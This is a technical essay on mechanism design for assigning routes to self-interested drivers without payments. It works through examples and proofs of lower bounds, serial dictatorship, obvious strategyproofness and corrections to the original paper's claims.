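# Strategyproof mechanisms for assigning routes to self-interested drivers on capacitated road networks

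## The assignment problem and what drivers can misreport

When the shortest routes across a city cannot carry everyone who wants to use them, some drivers have to take longer ones. In most cities, drivers choose their own routes and adjust to the congestion. Navigation systems make it possible for a central planner (a public body or a program) to assign routes instead. Drivers report their destinations, and the planner considers all the requests together and gives each driver a route. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2003), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, point out that the traffic pattern that is best overall may disadvantage some drivers. Those drivers have a reason to circumvent the planner, for example by reporting a false destination.

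Mechanism design, a field shared by economics and computer science, studies how a planner can reach a good outcome when the information needed to find it is held by people with their own interests. The designer looks for a decision rule, called a mechanism, under which those people do best by revealing what they know. In *Social Cost Guarantees in Smart Route Guidance*, Serafino, Ventre and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to assigning routes on a road network without payments, and they describe their work as the first on that problem.

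### The network and the rule

Serafino and colleagues represent the roads as a directed graph with a set V of junctions and a set E of one-way road segments between them. Each road e has a whole-number capacity c(e), the maximum number of drivers who may use it, and a positive cost w(e), such as its length. A two-way street is a pair of one-way roads with equal capacity and cost. There are n drivers. Driver i starts at a junction Oᵢ, which the planner knows, and wants to reach a junction Dᵢ, which is her only private information. In *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model*, a 2026 paper, the private information is a preferred arrival time instead.

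Each driver reports a destination, which may be false. A mechanism M takes the list of reports, D = (D₁, …, Dₙ), and returns one route per driver, written Mᵢ(D) for driver i. The routes must be feasible, meaning that no road carries more drivers than its capacity. The cost of a route P, written w(P), is the sum of the costs of its roads and is the same for every driver.

A small network can show most of what can go wrong. Ann and Ben are both driving home from a depot. A bridge of cost 1 leads from the depot to a square, and only one driver may use it. From the square, a street of cost 2 goes to Ann's home and a street of cost 1 goes to Ben's. Two ring roads also leave the depot, one to Ann's home at cost 5 and one to Ben's at cost 6. Every road except the bridge has room for both drivers.

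| Who gets the bridge | Ann's route cost | Ben's route cost | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ann | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Nobody | 5 | 6 | 11 |

### What counts as a good rule

The last column shows the *social cost*, the sum of all drivers' route costs. The lowest possible social cost here is 7, with Ben on the bridge. An assignment is *Pareto optimal* if no other feasible assignment makes one driver better off and none worse off. Ben on the bridge is Pareto optimal, and so is Ann on the bridge, since any change from there makes her worse off. Leaving the bridge empty is not, because Ann could use it without making Ben worse off. Pareto optimality rules out wasting the scarce place but doesn't determine who should get it, so a Pareto optimal assignment can have a social cost well above the minimum.

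A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is at least as good for a driver as any other, whatever the other drivers do. If two roads lead home, one of length 3 and one of length 5, and both have room for everyone, taking the shorter one is dominant. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if reporting the true destination is a dominant strategy for every driver. Suppose the planner always lets Ann choose first and then gives Ben the best remaining route. This rule is strategyproof because Ann gets her best route by telling the truth, and Ben cannot free the bridge by lying, since his report does not affect Ann's route.

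The rule that favours Ann produces a social cost of 9 on this network, where 7 was possible, a ratio of 9/7. The *approximation ratio* of a mechanism is the worst such ratio over all networks and all sets of drivers, so this rule's approximation ratio is at least 9/7. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, proposed this measure to quantify how much worse outcomes can get when a mechanism must be truthful and the planner cannot use payments. They consider a street where households report their addresses and a planner places one facility. Placing it at the median address minimises the sum of the distances, and nobody gains by lying. To minimise the longest walk, the planner would place it midway between the two outermost households, but then the household at one end can pull the facility closer by reporting an address further out. The best strategyproof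 rule without randomness has a longest walk of up to twice the minimum.

A randomised mechanism is *universally strategyproof* if no driver can gain by lying, whatever the draw. It is *strategyproof in expectation*, a weaker condition, if no driver can lower her average cost by lying, though after an unlucky draw she might have done better by lying. Tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben chooses first is universally strategyproof, because neither can gain by lying in either order.

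The last property is *non-bossiness*: a driver cannot change another's route by a report that leaves her own route unchanged. Suppose a third driver, Cara, lives along an empty country road and never uses the bridge. The planner gives the bridge to Ann if Cara reports the first village on that road and to Ben if she reports the second. This rule should count as bossy, since Cara's report decides who crosses a bridge she never uses. Under the literal definition, however, no rule is bossy here, because a route ends at the reported destination and a different report therefore always changes the driver's own route. The definition becomes useful if two routes count as the same when they take the same places on the roads that can fill up.

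Non-bossiness is less clearly desirable than its name suggests. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, reviews the usual defences, including the claim that the property discourages collusion, since Ben might otherwise offer Cara something to name the right village. Thomson finds that it gives too little protection against collusion to be justified on that ground, and concludes that its main merit is technical, because it helps researchers work out which rules are possible.

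### Roads that fill up and roads that slow down

In this model, extra drivers don't increase travel time on a road until it is full, and the flow never exceeds the road's capacity. Serafino and colleagues took these assumptions from Nesterov and de Palma's *Stationary Dynamic Solutions in Congested Transportation Networks* (2003).

The more familiar approach, which goes back to Beckmann and colleagues in 1956, makes the travel time on each road rise with its traffic. Bliemer and Raadsen (2017) point out that the traditional versions let flows exceed capacity, with only a steep rise in travel times, and give unrealistic results on heavily congested networks. Nesterov and de Palma add that a traffic counter may show a light flow on either an empty road or a jammed one, so a given flow does not correspond to a single travel time.

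When a road with a hard capacity limit is full, travel times depend on whether drivers or a planner choose the routes. Suppose two roads connect the same two places, one taking 10 minutes and the other 15, and each can carry 60 drivers a minute. If 100 drivers a minute want to make the trip and choose their own routes, a queue builds up on the short road until it also takes 15 minutes, as Nesterov and de Palma show, so everyone spends 15 minutes. A planner who admits 60 drivers a minute to the short road and sends the other 40 to the long one removes the queue and cuts the average to 12 minutes.

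All of that saving goes to the 60 drivers on the short road. While the queue was there, the two roads were equally good, so no driver could gain by lying. Once the planner removes the queue, a place on the short road saves a driver five minutes, and a driver can gain that time by making a false report that secures a place.

Serafino and colleagues model only the planned half of this picture and assume that everyone moves at free speed as long as no road carries more than its capacity. This is a strong simplification, because real roads slow down before they are full. But it makes each route's cost a fixed number, independent of who else is driving, and much of the theory depends on that. Work with rising delays tends to look different. In *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025) take origins and destinations as known and let drivers choose their routes. Automated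 intersections then influence those choices by treating requests from some routes as if they had come earlier or later. On a model of the Sioux Falls road network, this closed up to 71% of the gap between the traffic pattern drivers settle into and the best one.

### Why the planner does not charge

Payments would solve a good part of the problem. If the planner charges each driver the cost she imposes on the others (a VCG payment, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves), reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy and the planner can carry out the assignment with the lowest total cost. Excluding payments gives up these benefits for practical and political reasons.

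Serafino and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding payments. The system costs less to set up without toll booths, and computing exact VCG payments usually requires solving a hard optimisation problem, which is why earlier VCG-based proposals mostly covered only single intersections. Procaccia and Tennenholtz mention settings where ethics or law forbid payment, such as organ donation, and Kosay and colleagues mention the complaint that tolls weigh most on poorer drivers.

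The toll-booth argument against charging drivers looks weak by the standards of modern road charging. Serafino and colleagues themselves want to use cameras that read number plates to keep drivers off full roads, and the same cameras could be used to bill car owners. The fairness concern is stronger, but a rule without money has to ration road space in some other way, and a fixed order of priority is not obviously fairer than a price.

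### Leaving the assigned route

Drivers in this model do not have to take the routes they are assigned. Serafino and colleagues borrow this feature from *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010), which adds a stage after the planner's decision in which people choose how to use it. The paper calls this choice a reaction. For example, a planner decides where to build schools, and each family then picks one. The planner may also restrict reactions, which the paper calls imposition, by telling each family which school its child must attend.

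The planner's only restriction on driving is that no driver may enter a road that the other drivers' assigned routes already fill. Drivers may use any other road, because closing a road with spare capacity would waste it.

To make this exact, take an assignment S and count, for each road e, the drivers other than i whose assigned routes use it. If that number is below c(e), the road has a place for driver i. Her *reaction set* Rᵢ(S) consists of all routes from her origin to her true destination that use only roads with a place for her. Her cost under S is the cost of the cheapest route in that set:

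costᵢ(S, Dᵢ) = the minimum of w(P) over all routes P in Rᵢ(S).

The count excludes driver i, so she can use any place the planner has reserved for her, whatever she reported to get it. The routes in the set lead to her true destination, so reporting a false one can help her get there.

Suppose the planner gives the bridge to the driver whose reported destination is nearest to the square. If both drivers tell the truth, Ben gets it, and the social cost is 7. If Ann instead reports the square itself as her destination, the planner sends her over the bridge and puts Ben on his ring road. Ann crosses the bridge and continues home along a street with plenty of room. Her trip costs 3 instead of 5, and Ben's costs 6 instead of 2. Ann never enters a road that is closed to her.

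If the planner can force drivers to follow their assigned routes, any driver who makes a false report ends up in the wrong place. As long as drivers would rather take a detour than end up there, they gain nothing by lying, even under the minimum-cost assignment. If the planner can only close full roads, drivers can manipulate the minimum-cost assignment, as Serafino and colleagues prove.

Strategyproofness can now be stated in full. Write D₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except driver i. The mechanism M is strategyproof if, for every driver i, every true destination Dᵢ, every false one D′ᵢ and all reports D₋ᵢ,

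costᵢ(M(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ), Dᵢ) ≤ costᵢ(M(D′ᵢ, D₋ᵢ), Dᵢ).

On the right-hand side, she has misreported her destination, received a route to the false one, and then used that route as best she can to reach the true one.

### Why an honest driver stays on her route

A driver might also report truthfully and then ignore her assigned route. Serafino and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that a Pareto optimal assignment gives her no reason to do so, because her assigned route is already a lowest-cost route in her reaction set.

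Let S be Pareto optimal, and suppose that driver i has a route P in Rᵢ(S) with a lower cost than her assigned one. Moving her to P and leaving everyone else on their current routes gives a feasible assignment, because each road of P has fewer other drivers than its capacity and traffic does not increase on any other road. The move reduces her cost and leaves the other drivers' costs unchanged, which contradicts the Pareto optimality of S.

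The same argument applies to groups. In a Pareto optimal assignment, no group of drivers can switch routes together, using only the capacity the other drivers leave free, and make at least one member better off without making another worse off.

The converse fails. For example, two drivers from the same depot might each be assigned the bridge that suits the other, where each bridge has capacity 1. Neither can gain by switching bridges alone, because the bridge she wants is full, but both would gain from a swap.

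The proof also relies on fixed route costs. If travel times rose with traffic, driver i's arrival on P would slow the drivers already there, and "nobody is worse off" would no longer follow. Theorem 1 does not protect against false reports, because it applies only to drivers whose routes lead to their true destinations. Ann's route would have suited a driver who wanted to go to the square, but that was not her true destination.

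### One free place, counted twice

The definitions as printed do not quite support this proof. Serafino and colleagues define social cost as the sum of the drivers' costs after reactions, costᵢ(S, Dᵢ). Each driver's best reaction is calculated as if all the others stay on their assigned routes, so the sum may include journeys that cannot all take place together.

In the wasteful assignment in the table, both drivers take their ring roads and the bridge is empty. The bridge has a free place for each driver considered separately, so the printed definition gives Ann a cost of 3 and Ben a cost of 2. The social cost is then 5, which is lower than any real pair of journeys on this network can achieve, so the worst of the three assignments ranks as the best.

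Pareto optimality has the same problem. By this accounting, Ann's cost of 3 and Ben's cost of 2 are the lowest either driver could get, so leaving the bridge empty is Pareto optimal, even though both drivers have an obvious reason to leave their routes. Theorem 1 is then false. Its proof fails at the step where the others' costs stay the same, because when Ann takes the free place, Ben loses a reaction he had been counting on.

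This can be fixed by measuring social cost and Pareto optimality by the lengths of the assigned routes, w(Mᵢ(D)), and using reaction sets only to judge what a driver could gain by lying or by leaving her route. The paper's proofs already do this, since they calculate social cost as the sum of the lengths of assigned routes. By Theorem 1, assigned routes and reaction sets give the same cost for a truthful driver in a Pareto optimal assignment.

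### Waiting for free

The other difficulty is time. Serafino and colleagues start from a model in which each road also has a transit time, all drivers are present at time 0, and a road's capacity limits how many drivers are on it at any given moment. To avoid reasoning about individual moments, they convert this model into a time-expanded network, a construction that Ford and Fulkerson introduced in the 1950s.

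The translation makes one copy of every junction for each time step up to some horizon T. A road from v to w that takes three steps becomes a series of links, from v at time 0 to w at time 3, from v at time 1 to w at time 4, and so on, each with the capacity and cost of the original road. A journey through time is now an ordinary route through a larger graph, and results about static networks apply to it. (The fit is a little loose. Each link limits how many drivers enter the road at one step, whereas the original model limits how many are on it at once.)

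A driver who waits at a junction also needs a link, from that junction at one time step to the same junction at the next. *Minimum-Cost Flows Over Time*, a 2022 paper, treats these holdover links as optional and omits them. Serafino and colleagues include them, with unlimited capacity and zero cost.

With those links in place, capacity is no longer scarce. Suppose the bridge takes one time step to cross. Ann crosses at time 0 while Ben waits at the depot, and Ben crosses at time 1. Ann's route costs 3, Ben's costs 2, and neither needs a ring road. On any network with any number of drivers, if the horizon is long enough, drivers can start one at a time, each after the last has arrived, and each can take her shortest route. If cost means distance and waiting adds no cost, each driver then has the lowest cost she could have under any rule, so no lie can help her. The lowest-cost assignment would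 be strategyproof, and the approximation ratio would be 1.

Serafino and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result, that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. The two results are consistent only because the proof assumes that when two drivers want a road of capacity 1, one gets it and the other cannot wait to use it afterward.

So the results need an assumption that keeps capacity scarce. One option is a static capacity, where c(e) limits the total number of drivers the planner may assign to road e, for instance within one rush-hour window. Two drivers who cross an hour apart then both count toward the limit.

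The alternative is to charge for waiting, as *Multi-agent Path Planning and Network Flow* (2012) does, at one unit for every step in which an agent does not move. Such a charge is easy to justify on streets because, as Groß and Skutella remark in *A tight bound on the speed-up through storage for quickest multi-commodity flows* (2014), a car can only stop where there is parking space, and keeping that space free costs money. But forbidding waiting altogether can slow traffic. Groß and Skutella construct networks with several origins and destinations on which traffic gets through almost twice as fast if it may pause on the way.

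How much scarcity a waiting charge restores depends on its size. If Ben is charged 1 for his step at the depot, his trip costs 3, so losing the bridge to Ann costs him 1 rather than 4. The ring road is as good as waiting only if the charge is 4 or more, and the numbers in the table hold again only then. An example with a large loss under static capacity may therefore have a small one when the waiting charge is low. The static reading avoids this dependence, and the proofs of Serafino and colleagues use it.

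## Why the cheapest overall assignment rewards false destinations

Ann got the bridge by naming the square as her destination. Serafino and colleagues use similar lies to prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Their proof uses seven junctions, lettered A to G, and two drivers who both start at A. Dora is going to D and Gus to G.

Road AF has room for only one of the two drivers, and every other road has room for both. Each road can be driven in both directions and is the same length either way. Two of the lengths depend on a number K, which will be made large later in the proof.

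| Road | AB | BC | CD | CE | AF | FE | ED | EG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 1 | K | 1 | 1 | 1 | K − 1 | 1 | 1 |

We start with K = 2. Junction E is then 2 away from A through F and 4 away through B and C. Dora can also reach D directly from C, so losing AF hurts her less than it hurts Gus.

| Who gets AF | Dora's route cost | Gus's route cost | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
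| Gus | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Dora | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A planner who minimises social cost gives AF to Gus. Suppose Dora reports F instead of D. If the planner gives her AF, her trip to F appears to cost 1 and Gus's trip costs 5, for a total of 6. If Gus gets AF, Dora has to reach F through B, C and E at a cost of 5, and the total is 8. So the planner gives AF to Dora.

She drives to F and continues through E to D, a route in her reaction set. Her trip costs 3 instead of 4, and Gus's costs 5 instead of 3. The planner's assignment has a total cost of 6, but the two trips actually cost 8.

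The lie works because it exaggerates what Dora would lose without AF. She would really lose 1, but a driver bound for F would lose 4, more than Gus's loss of 2. The minimum-cost rule gives the scarce road to whoever appears to lose most without it, and a driver can change her apparent loss by naming a different destination.

### Why no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3

The planner could stop this by refusing to assign AF to Dora when she reports F, but it sees only her report, and on another day she may really be going to F. The refusal would then send her on a long detour even though she reported honestly, and the detour grows with K.

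The next table gives the lowest total cost for each possible holder of AF. The left column lists each pair of reports, with Dora's first. A driver who has to reach F without using AF travels 1 + K + 1 + (K − 1) = 2K + 1.

| Reports | Dora gets AF | Gus gets AF | Nobody gets AF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (D, G) | 2K + 4 | 2K + 3 | 2K + 5 |
| (F, G) | K + 4 | 3K + 2 | 3K + 4 |
| (D, F) | 3K + 2 | K + 3 | 3K + 3 |

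Take any deterministic strategyproof rule, and suppose that it gives AF to Gus when the reports are (D, G). Dora then pays K + 2. If she could get onto AF by reporting F, she would pay K + 1, so the rule has to keep AF closed to her when the reports are (F, G). The only way to close it is to assign it to Gus, because an empty AF would be open to her. The total on (F, G) is therefore at least 3K + 2, where K + 4 was possible, and the ratio is at least

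(3K + 2)/(K + 4) = 3 − 10/(K + 4).

Suppose instead that the rule gives AF to Dora when the reports are (D, G). Now Gus is the one with a reason to lie. He pays K + 3, and with AF he would pay K + 1. If he reports F, the rule has to keep AF closed to him by leaving it with Dora. On (D, F) the total is then at least 3K + 2, where K + 3 was possible, and the ratio is at least

(3K + 2)/(K + 3) = 3 − 7/(K + 3).

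Both ratios approach 3 as K grows. They are 4/3 and 8/5 when K = 2, and 2.9 and about 2.93 when K = 96. To rule out a guarantee of 3 − ε for small ε, it is enough to take K = (10 − 4ε)/ε, which makes the smaller ratio exactly 3 − ε. The printed proof sets K to the minimum of 2 and this number. This must be a slip for the maximum, because the smaller ratio is at most 4/3 when K is at most 2.

The proof as printed considers only the two Pareto optimal assignments on (D, G), but a strategyproof rule may be wasteful and could leave AF empty there. AF would then be open to both drivers, and neither would gain by reporting F. Such a rule could still choose the best assignment on both (F, G) and (D, F). On (D, G) its total would be 2K + 5 against 2K + 3, a negligible relative loss for large K.

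This rule fails because of the case where both drivers report F. To do well on the other two pairs, it has to give AF to Dora on (F, G) and to Gus on (D, F). If it gives AF to Dora on (F, F), she gains by lying when she is going to D and Gus reports F, since reporting D costs her K + 2 and reporting F costs her K + 1. If it does not give AF to Dora on (F, F), Gus gains by lying when he is going to G and Dora reports F, since reporting G costs him K + 3 and reporting F costs him K + 1. So no deterministic strategyproof rule chooses the best assignment on both (F, G) and (D, F), whatever it does on (D, G), and the bound of 3 holds for wasteful rules as well.

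### Rules that draw lots

A planner might do better by randomizing. A universally strategyproof rule is in effect a lottery over deterministic strategyproof rules, judged by its expected cost. Proving a limit on such rules looks harder, because the proof must find, for every possible lottery, reports on which it does badly.

Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, lets us move the randomness from the rule to the reports. If every deterministic strategyproof rule has a high average cost over a fixed list of cases with a fixed probability for each, then so does every lottery over those rules, since an average of high numbers is high. The lottery must therefore do badly on at least one case in the list. *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* (Mu'alem and Schapira, 2015) describes this as a game in which one player picks the case, the other picks the truthful rule, and the score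 is the approximation ratio.

Serafino and colleagues apply the principle to their network with K = 2. Their list contains (D, G) with probability 2/3 and (F, G) with probability 1/3. The minimum costs are 7 and 6, so the expected minimum is

2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 6 = 20/3.

A deterministic strategyproof rule that assigns AF in both cases has to give it to the same driver each time. If Gus has it on (D, G), he must keep it on (F, G), as shown above. If Dora has it on (D, G), she must also have it when she is really going to F, or she would report D to get it. Her expected total and his come out equal:

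- AF always to Dora: 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 6 = 22/3
- AF always to Gus: 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 8 = 22/3

Leaving AF empty has a higher cost. Every deterministic strategyproof rule therefore has an expected cost of at least 22/3 on this list, and no lottery over such rules can guarantee a ratio below (22/3)/(20/3) = 11/10. The weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the two kinds of rule the same expected cost. With any other weights, one kind would have a lower expected cost, and the bound would be lower.

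A larger K hardly helps here. A rule that always gives AF to Dora loses a single unit of length on (D, G) and nothing on (F, G), so its ratio on this list tends to 1 as K grows. The weakness comes from the choice of cases, and the same network yields a much better bound from (F, G) and (D, F) with probability 1/2 each. No deterministic strategyproof rule is right on both, and a mistake on either one costs at least 3K + 2. The two totals therefore add up to at least (K + 3) + (3K + 2) = 4K + 5, while the two minimum costs add up to 2K + 7. The ratio is

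(4K + 5)/(2K + 7) = 2 − 9/(2K + 7),

which is about 1.18 for K = 2 and 1.96 for K = 100. So no lottery over strategyproof rules can guarantee a ratio below 2.

Mu'alem and Schapira used a similar list to show that no universally truthful rule for scheduling tasks on n machines can guarantee a ratio below 2 − 1/n. Their list consists mainly of n variants of one case, and a truthful rule can choose the best schedule in at most one of them.

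The bound of 2 also applies to rules that are strategyproof only in expectation. Let p be the chance that Dora gets AF on (F, G), r the chance that Gus gets it on (D, F), and q the chance that Dora gets it when both report F. When Gus is going to G, he could make AF available to himself more often by reporting F if q were smaller than p, so p ≤ q. The same reasoning for Dora when she is going to D gives r ≤ 1 − q, because Gus can hold AF on (F, F) only when she does not. Adding the two gives p + r ≤ 1, so a lottery can divide its mistakes between the two cases but cannot reduce their expected total.

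### The gap between the bounds and known rules

These limits cannot be raised for two drivers. Serafino and colleagues show that assigning routes to drivers in a fixed order guarantees a ratio of 2ⁿ − 1 for n drivers on networks with enough spare capacity, and that drawing the order at random guarantees n. For two drivers, the guarantees are 3 and 2, which match the limits.

The gap starts with three drivers, when the guarantee is 7 for the fixed order and 3 for the random order. With ten drivers, the guarantees are 1,023 and 10, but the network with Dora and Gus still proves only 3 and 2.

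A low bound of this kind may mean only that nobody has found a better proof. In *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened with the scheduling problem, where payments are allowed and the aim is to finish the last task as early as possible. The first lower bound for deterministic truthful rules was 2. Later papers raised it to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and the final answer was n, the number of machines. For universally truthful rules, Anastasiadis and colleagues used Yao's principle to replace Mu'alem and Schapira's bound, which is always below 2, with one of roughly n/12.

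There is now a similar result for a problem close to route assignment. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that match n people to n items, where a person's cost is the distance to her item. It proves that every deterministic, truthful and Pareto optimal rule has a worst-case ratio of at least 2ⁿ − 1.

Their construction translates into roads. Let n drivers start from one depot with n very short exit roads, each with capacity 1. The exits join a long straight road at positions 0, 2, 4, 8, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the drivers' destinations lie at 1, 2, 4, 8, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the best assignment, the driver going to 1 takes the exit at 0, every other driver takes the exit at her destination, and the total cost is about 1. If the driver going to 1 takes the exit at 2 instead, the driver going to 2 has to take the exit at 4, and so on, until the driver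 with the furthest destination is left with the exit at 0. With three drivers, the costs are then 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7.

Charikar and colleagues show that any deterministic rule with these properties sends the furthest driver to the exit at 0 for at least one way of distributing the destinations among the drivers. In their proof, agents lie only by naming another point on the line, which a driver can also do by reporting a false destination. So no deterministic rule that is strategyproof and Pareto optimal can have a better guarantee than a fixed order of priority.

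The known limits on wasteful rules and lotteries are weaker. Charikar and colleagues prove a lower bound for every truthful matching rule, including randomised ones. The bound grows with n, but so slowly that their construction needs about 113,000 people to force a ratio of 4. The argument carries over to the depot for lotteries over strategyproof rules. Even a lottery therefore can't provide a fixed guarantee that holds for any number of drivers, but a guarantee far better than n remains conceivable.

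These limits depend on the absence of payments. With VCG payments, the planner could give AF to Gus and leave Dora no reason to lie. The limits don't come from a shortage of computing power, since the best assignment for Dora and Gus takes a minute to find by hand. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) makes the same point about placing a facility on a network.

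They are also worst cases. The ratio comes near 3 only if the junction at the end of the full road is close to the depot by that road and very far away by any other. A city junction usually has another approach nearby, which corresponds to a small K, and with K = 2 the guaranteed loss is only a third. Serafino and colleagues also found far smaller losses when they ran the two priority rules on maps of Rome and New York.

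## Assigning routes in a fixed order of priority

The simpler of the two priority rules takes the drivers in a fixed order and gives each the cheapest route still open to her. Economists call it *serial dictatorship*. The planner settles the order before anyone reports a destination, for instance by date of registration, and then goes through three steps for each driver in turn:

1. Find the cheapest route from her origin to her reported destination, using only roads with a place left.
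2. Assign her that route.
3. Subtract one from the capacity of every road on it.

A driver's *residual network* is what remains of the network when her turn comes. On the network with one bridge, the first driver in the order gets the bridge.

The rule comes from problems where each person receives one object, such as a house. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) defines it the same way for those problems, with agents taking turns in a set order and each receiving her favorite remaining object. Robotics researchers call it prioritized planning. Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018), in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, trace that version to a 1987 paper by Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez, in which each robot plans a minimum-cost path that avoids the paths of all higher-priority robots. Unlike a house, a path or route takes up a place on every road along the way,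 which causes most of the difficulties below.

The rule is fast because it needs only one shortest-path search per driver. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method, takes on the order of m + v log v steps on a network with v junctions and m roads. The map of Rome that Serafino and colleagues used has 3,353 junctions and 8,870 roads, so one search takes roughly 50,000 steps and a thousand drivers need about 50 million, which takes seconds on a laptop. Searches that are faster in theory now exist for very large road networks. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025) gave the first algorithm to beat Dijkstra's bound on sparse one-way networks, with a running time of order m(log v)^(2/3). *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) reduced the time to about v√(log v), up to a factor that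 grows extremely slowly, for networks where m is proportional to v, as it is for streets.

### Why a false destination does not help

The proof has to cover drivers who report a false destination, receive a route and then drive somewhere else. For a driver i, with all other drivers' reports fixed, let Nᵢ be her residual network and c* the minimum cost of a route in Nᵢ to her true destination.

Driver i's report has no effect on Nᵢ. Driver 1's route depends only on the first report, driver 2's only on the first two, and so on, so the routes of everyone ahead of driver i are the same whatever she reports.

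Suppose she lies, and let S′ be the final assignment. Her reaction set Rᵢ(S′) depends on the routes of the drivers both ahead of her and behind her. Counting only the drivers ahead of her leaves at least as many places on each road, so every route in Rᵢ(S′) is also in Nᵢ and costs at least c*.

If she tells the truth, the planner assigns her a route of cost c*. The drivers behind her cannot take her places on it, because the planner subtracts those places from the remaining capacity before assigning their routes. Her cost is therefore exactly c*, and no lie can lower it.

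The same argument shows that an honest driver has no lower-cost route to switch to. It doesn't rely on Theorem 1, which guarantees this for Pareto optimal assignments, because serial dictatorship is not always Pareto optimal. Serafino and colleagues list Pareto optimality among its properties without stating a condition, but it can fail when two routes cost the same. If Ann's ring road cost 3, she would be indifferent between it and the bridge, and sending her over the bridge would raise Ben's cost from 2 to 6 without lowering hers. Ties like this are common on a street grid. Without ties, the property holds. Driver 1 has a single lowest-cost route, and any change that does not hurt her must leave her on it. That leaves driver 2 with a single lowest-cost route in N₂, and so on down the list.

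The rule is also non-bossy in the sense that driver i's report doesn't affect the drivers ahead of her, and it affects those behind her only through the places she takes on roads that can fill up.

### Reporting a destination or choosing a route

A rule can be strategyproof without the drivers realising it. Suppose Ann comes second and reports her destination without knowing which routes are left. If she tells the truth, the bridge may be full and she may pay 5. If she falsely names the square, the bridge may be free and she may pay 3. To see that lying doesn't help, she has to compare the two reports in each case. If the bridge is full, naming the square won't open it, and if it is free, she gets it by telling the truth too.

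Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard that makes this kind of reasoning unnecessary. An honest strategy is *obviously dominant* if, for any deviation, its worst possible outcome from the first moment the two call for different actions is at least as good as the deviation's best possible outcome from that moment. Ann's honest sealed report fails this test because its worst possible outcome, 5, is worse than the best possible outcome of a deviation, 3.

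The same rule passes if the planner calls the drivers in order, shows each one the roads that still have room, and lets her pick a route. Ann now sees whether the bridge is open. If she picks her lowest-cost route home, her cost is exactly the cost of that route, whatever happens later. Any other choice still has to get her home through the same residual network, so her cost cannot be lower even in the best case.

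Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant knowing only which outcomes might follow each of her own actions, and not how they depend on what the others do. Li also proves that a rule has obviously dominant strategies exactly when a planner can carry it out with promises that each participant can check from her own dealings with the planner. Here the planner would promise Ann that the roads on her screen are open and that her choice will stay open. With sealed reports, she would have to trust a program to process other people's destinations in the stated order.

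Li shows that under an obviously strategyproof rule, no coalition can deviate together so that every member gains. When routes are assigned in a fixed order, the coalition member who comes first faces the same residual network whatever the coalition plans, so she gains nothing. The group can still pay her to give up a place.

Li tested the difference in a laboratory at Ohio State University. Students in groups of four competed for four money prizes worth between $0 and $1.25, with the values visible to everyone. Each student learned her priority and then either submitted a ranking of the prizes or, in other groups, picked a prize when her turn came. Ranking the prizes by value was a dominant strategy, yet 36% of the games with rankings ended in a different outcome from the one it produces, against 7% of the games with picking in turn. Practice helped less than the format did, and in the last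 five of ten rounds the figures were 29% and 7%. The most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize above the best.

The same confusion appears when more is at stake. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, cites a survey in which 17% of applicants for American medical residencies admitted to submitting an untruthful ranking, although in simulations the chance of gaining from one was about 1 in 10,000. Drivers may do better, since naming a destination is more natural than composing a ranking, but a driver who has heard that places on the bridge are scarce has the same motive to misreport.

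Having drivers pick routes in turn is slow. Li's groups of four took 40 seconds on average, or about ten seconds per person, and at that speed a thousand drivers would need nearly three hours. An app that knows a driver's destination could pick for her instantly, but she would again be reporting her destination to a program, and she would have to trust it to pick as she would.

### When the last driver has no route

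In a serial dictatorship, everyone gets a house if there are at least as many houses as people, but a driver can be left without a route because one driver may take up places on many roads. Serafino and colleagues claim that K drivers will all get routes on a K-edge-connected network, meaning one that stays connected when fewer than K roads close. Their one-sentence proof is that such a network has, between any two junctions, at least K routes that share no roads.

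This is true of each pair of junctions taken separately, but the proof needs each earlier driver to block at most one of the later driver's K routes, and a single driver can block several. In one example, four junctions P, Q, R and S form a one-way ring, P → Q → R → S → P, where each road has length 1. Two-way streets of length 10 join the opposite junctions, P with R and Q with S. Every road has capacity 1 in each direction it allows. The network is 2-edge-connected, since any junction can still reach any other after one road closes.

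Hal drives from P to S, and Ida drives from R to Q. Hal goes first and takes the ring, P → Q → R → S, at a cost of 3. Ida has to cross from the P–R side to the Q–S side. Only two roads lead across, P → Q and R → S, and Hal is using both, so Ida has no route. If Ida goes first, she takes R → S → P → Q, which also uses both roads and leaves Hal without a route. Both drivers could complete their trips if Hal took P → R → S and Ida took R → P → Q, at a cost of 11 each.

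The claim can fail however well connected the network is. For any K, one can join two well-connected districts by K one-way roads in each direction and make the streets inside the districts long. The first driver's shortest route may then weave back and forth between the districts until it has used all K roads out of her district, leaving no route for the second driver.

On a 2-edge-connected network of two-way streets, the first driver always leaves a route for the second. This is because a cheapest route never uses both directions of one street, so a driver who leaves a district twice must return by a third street. The third driver may have no route. If three streets join two districts, the first driver can leave by one, return by another and leave again by the last. The second driver then takes the only remaining exit, leaving none for the third.

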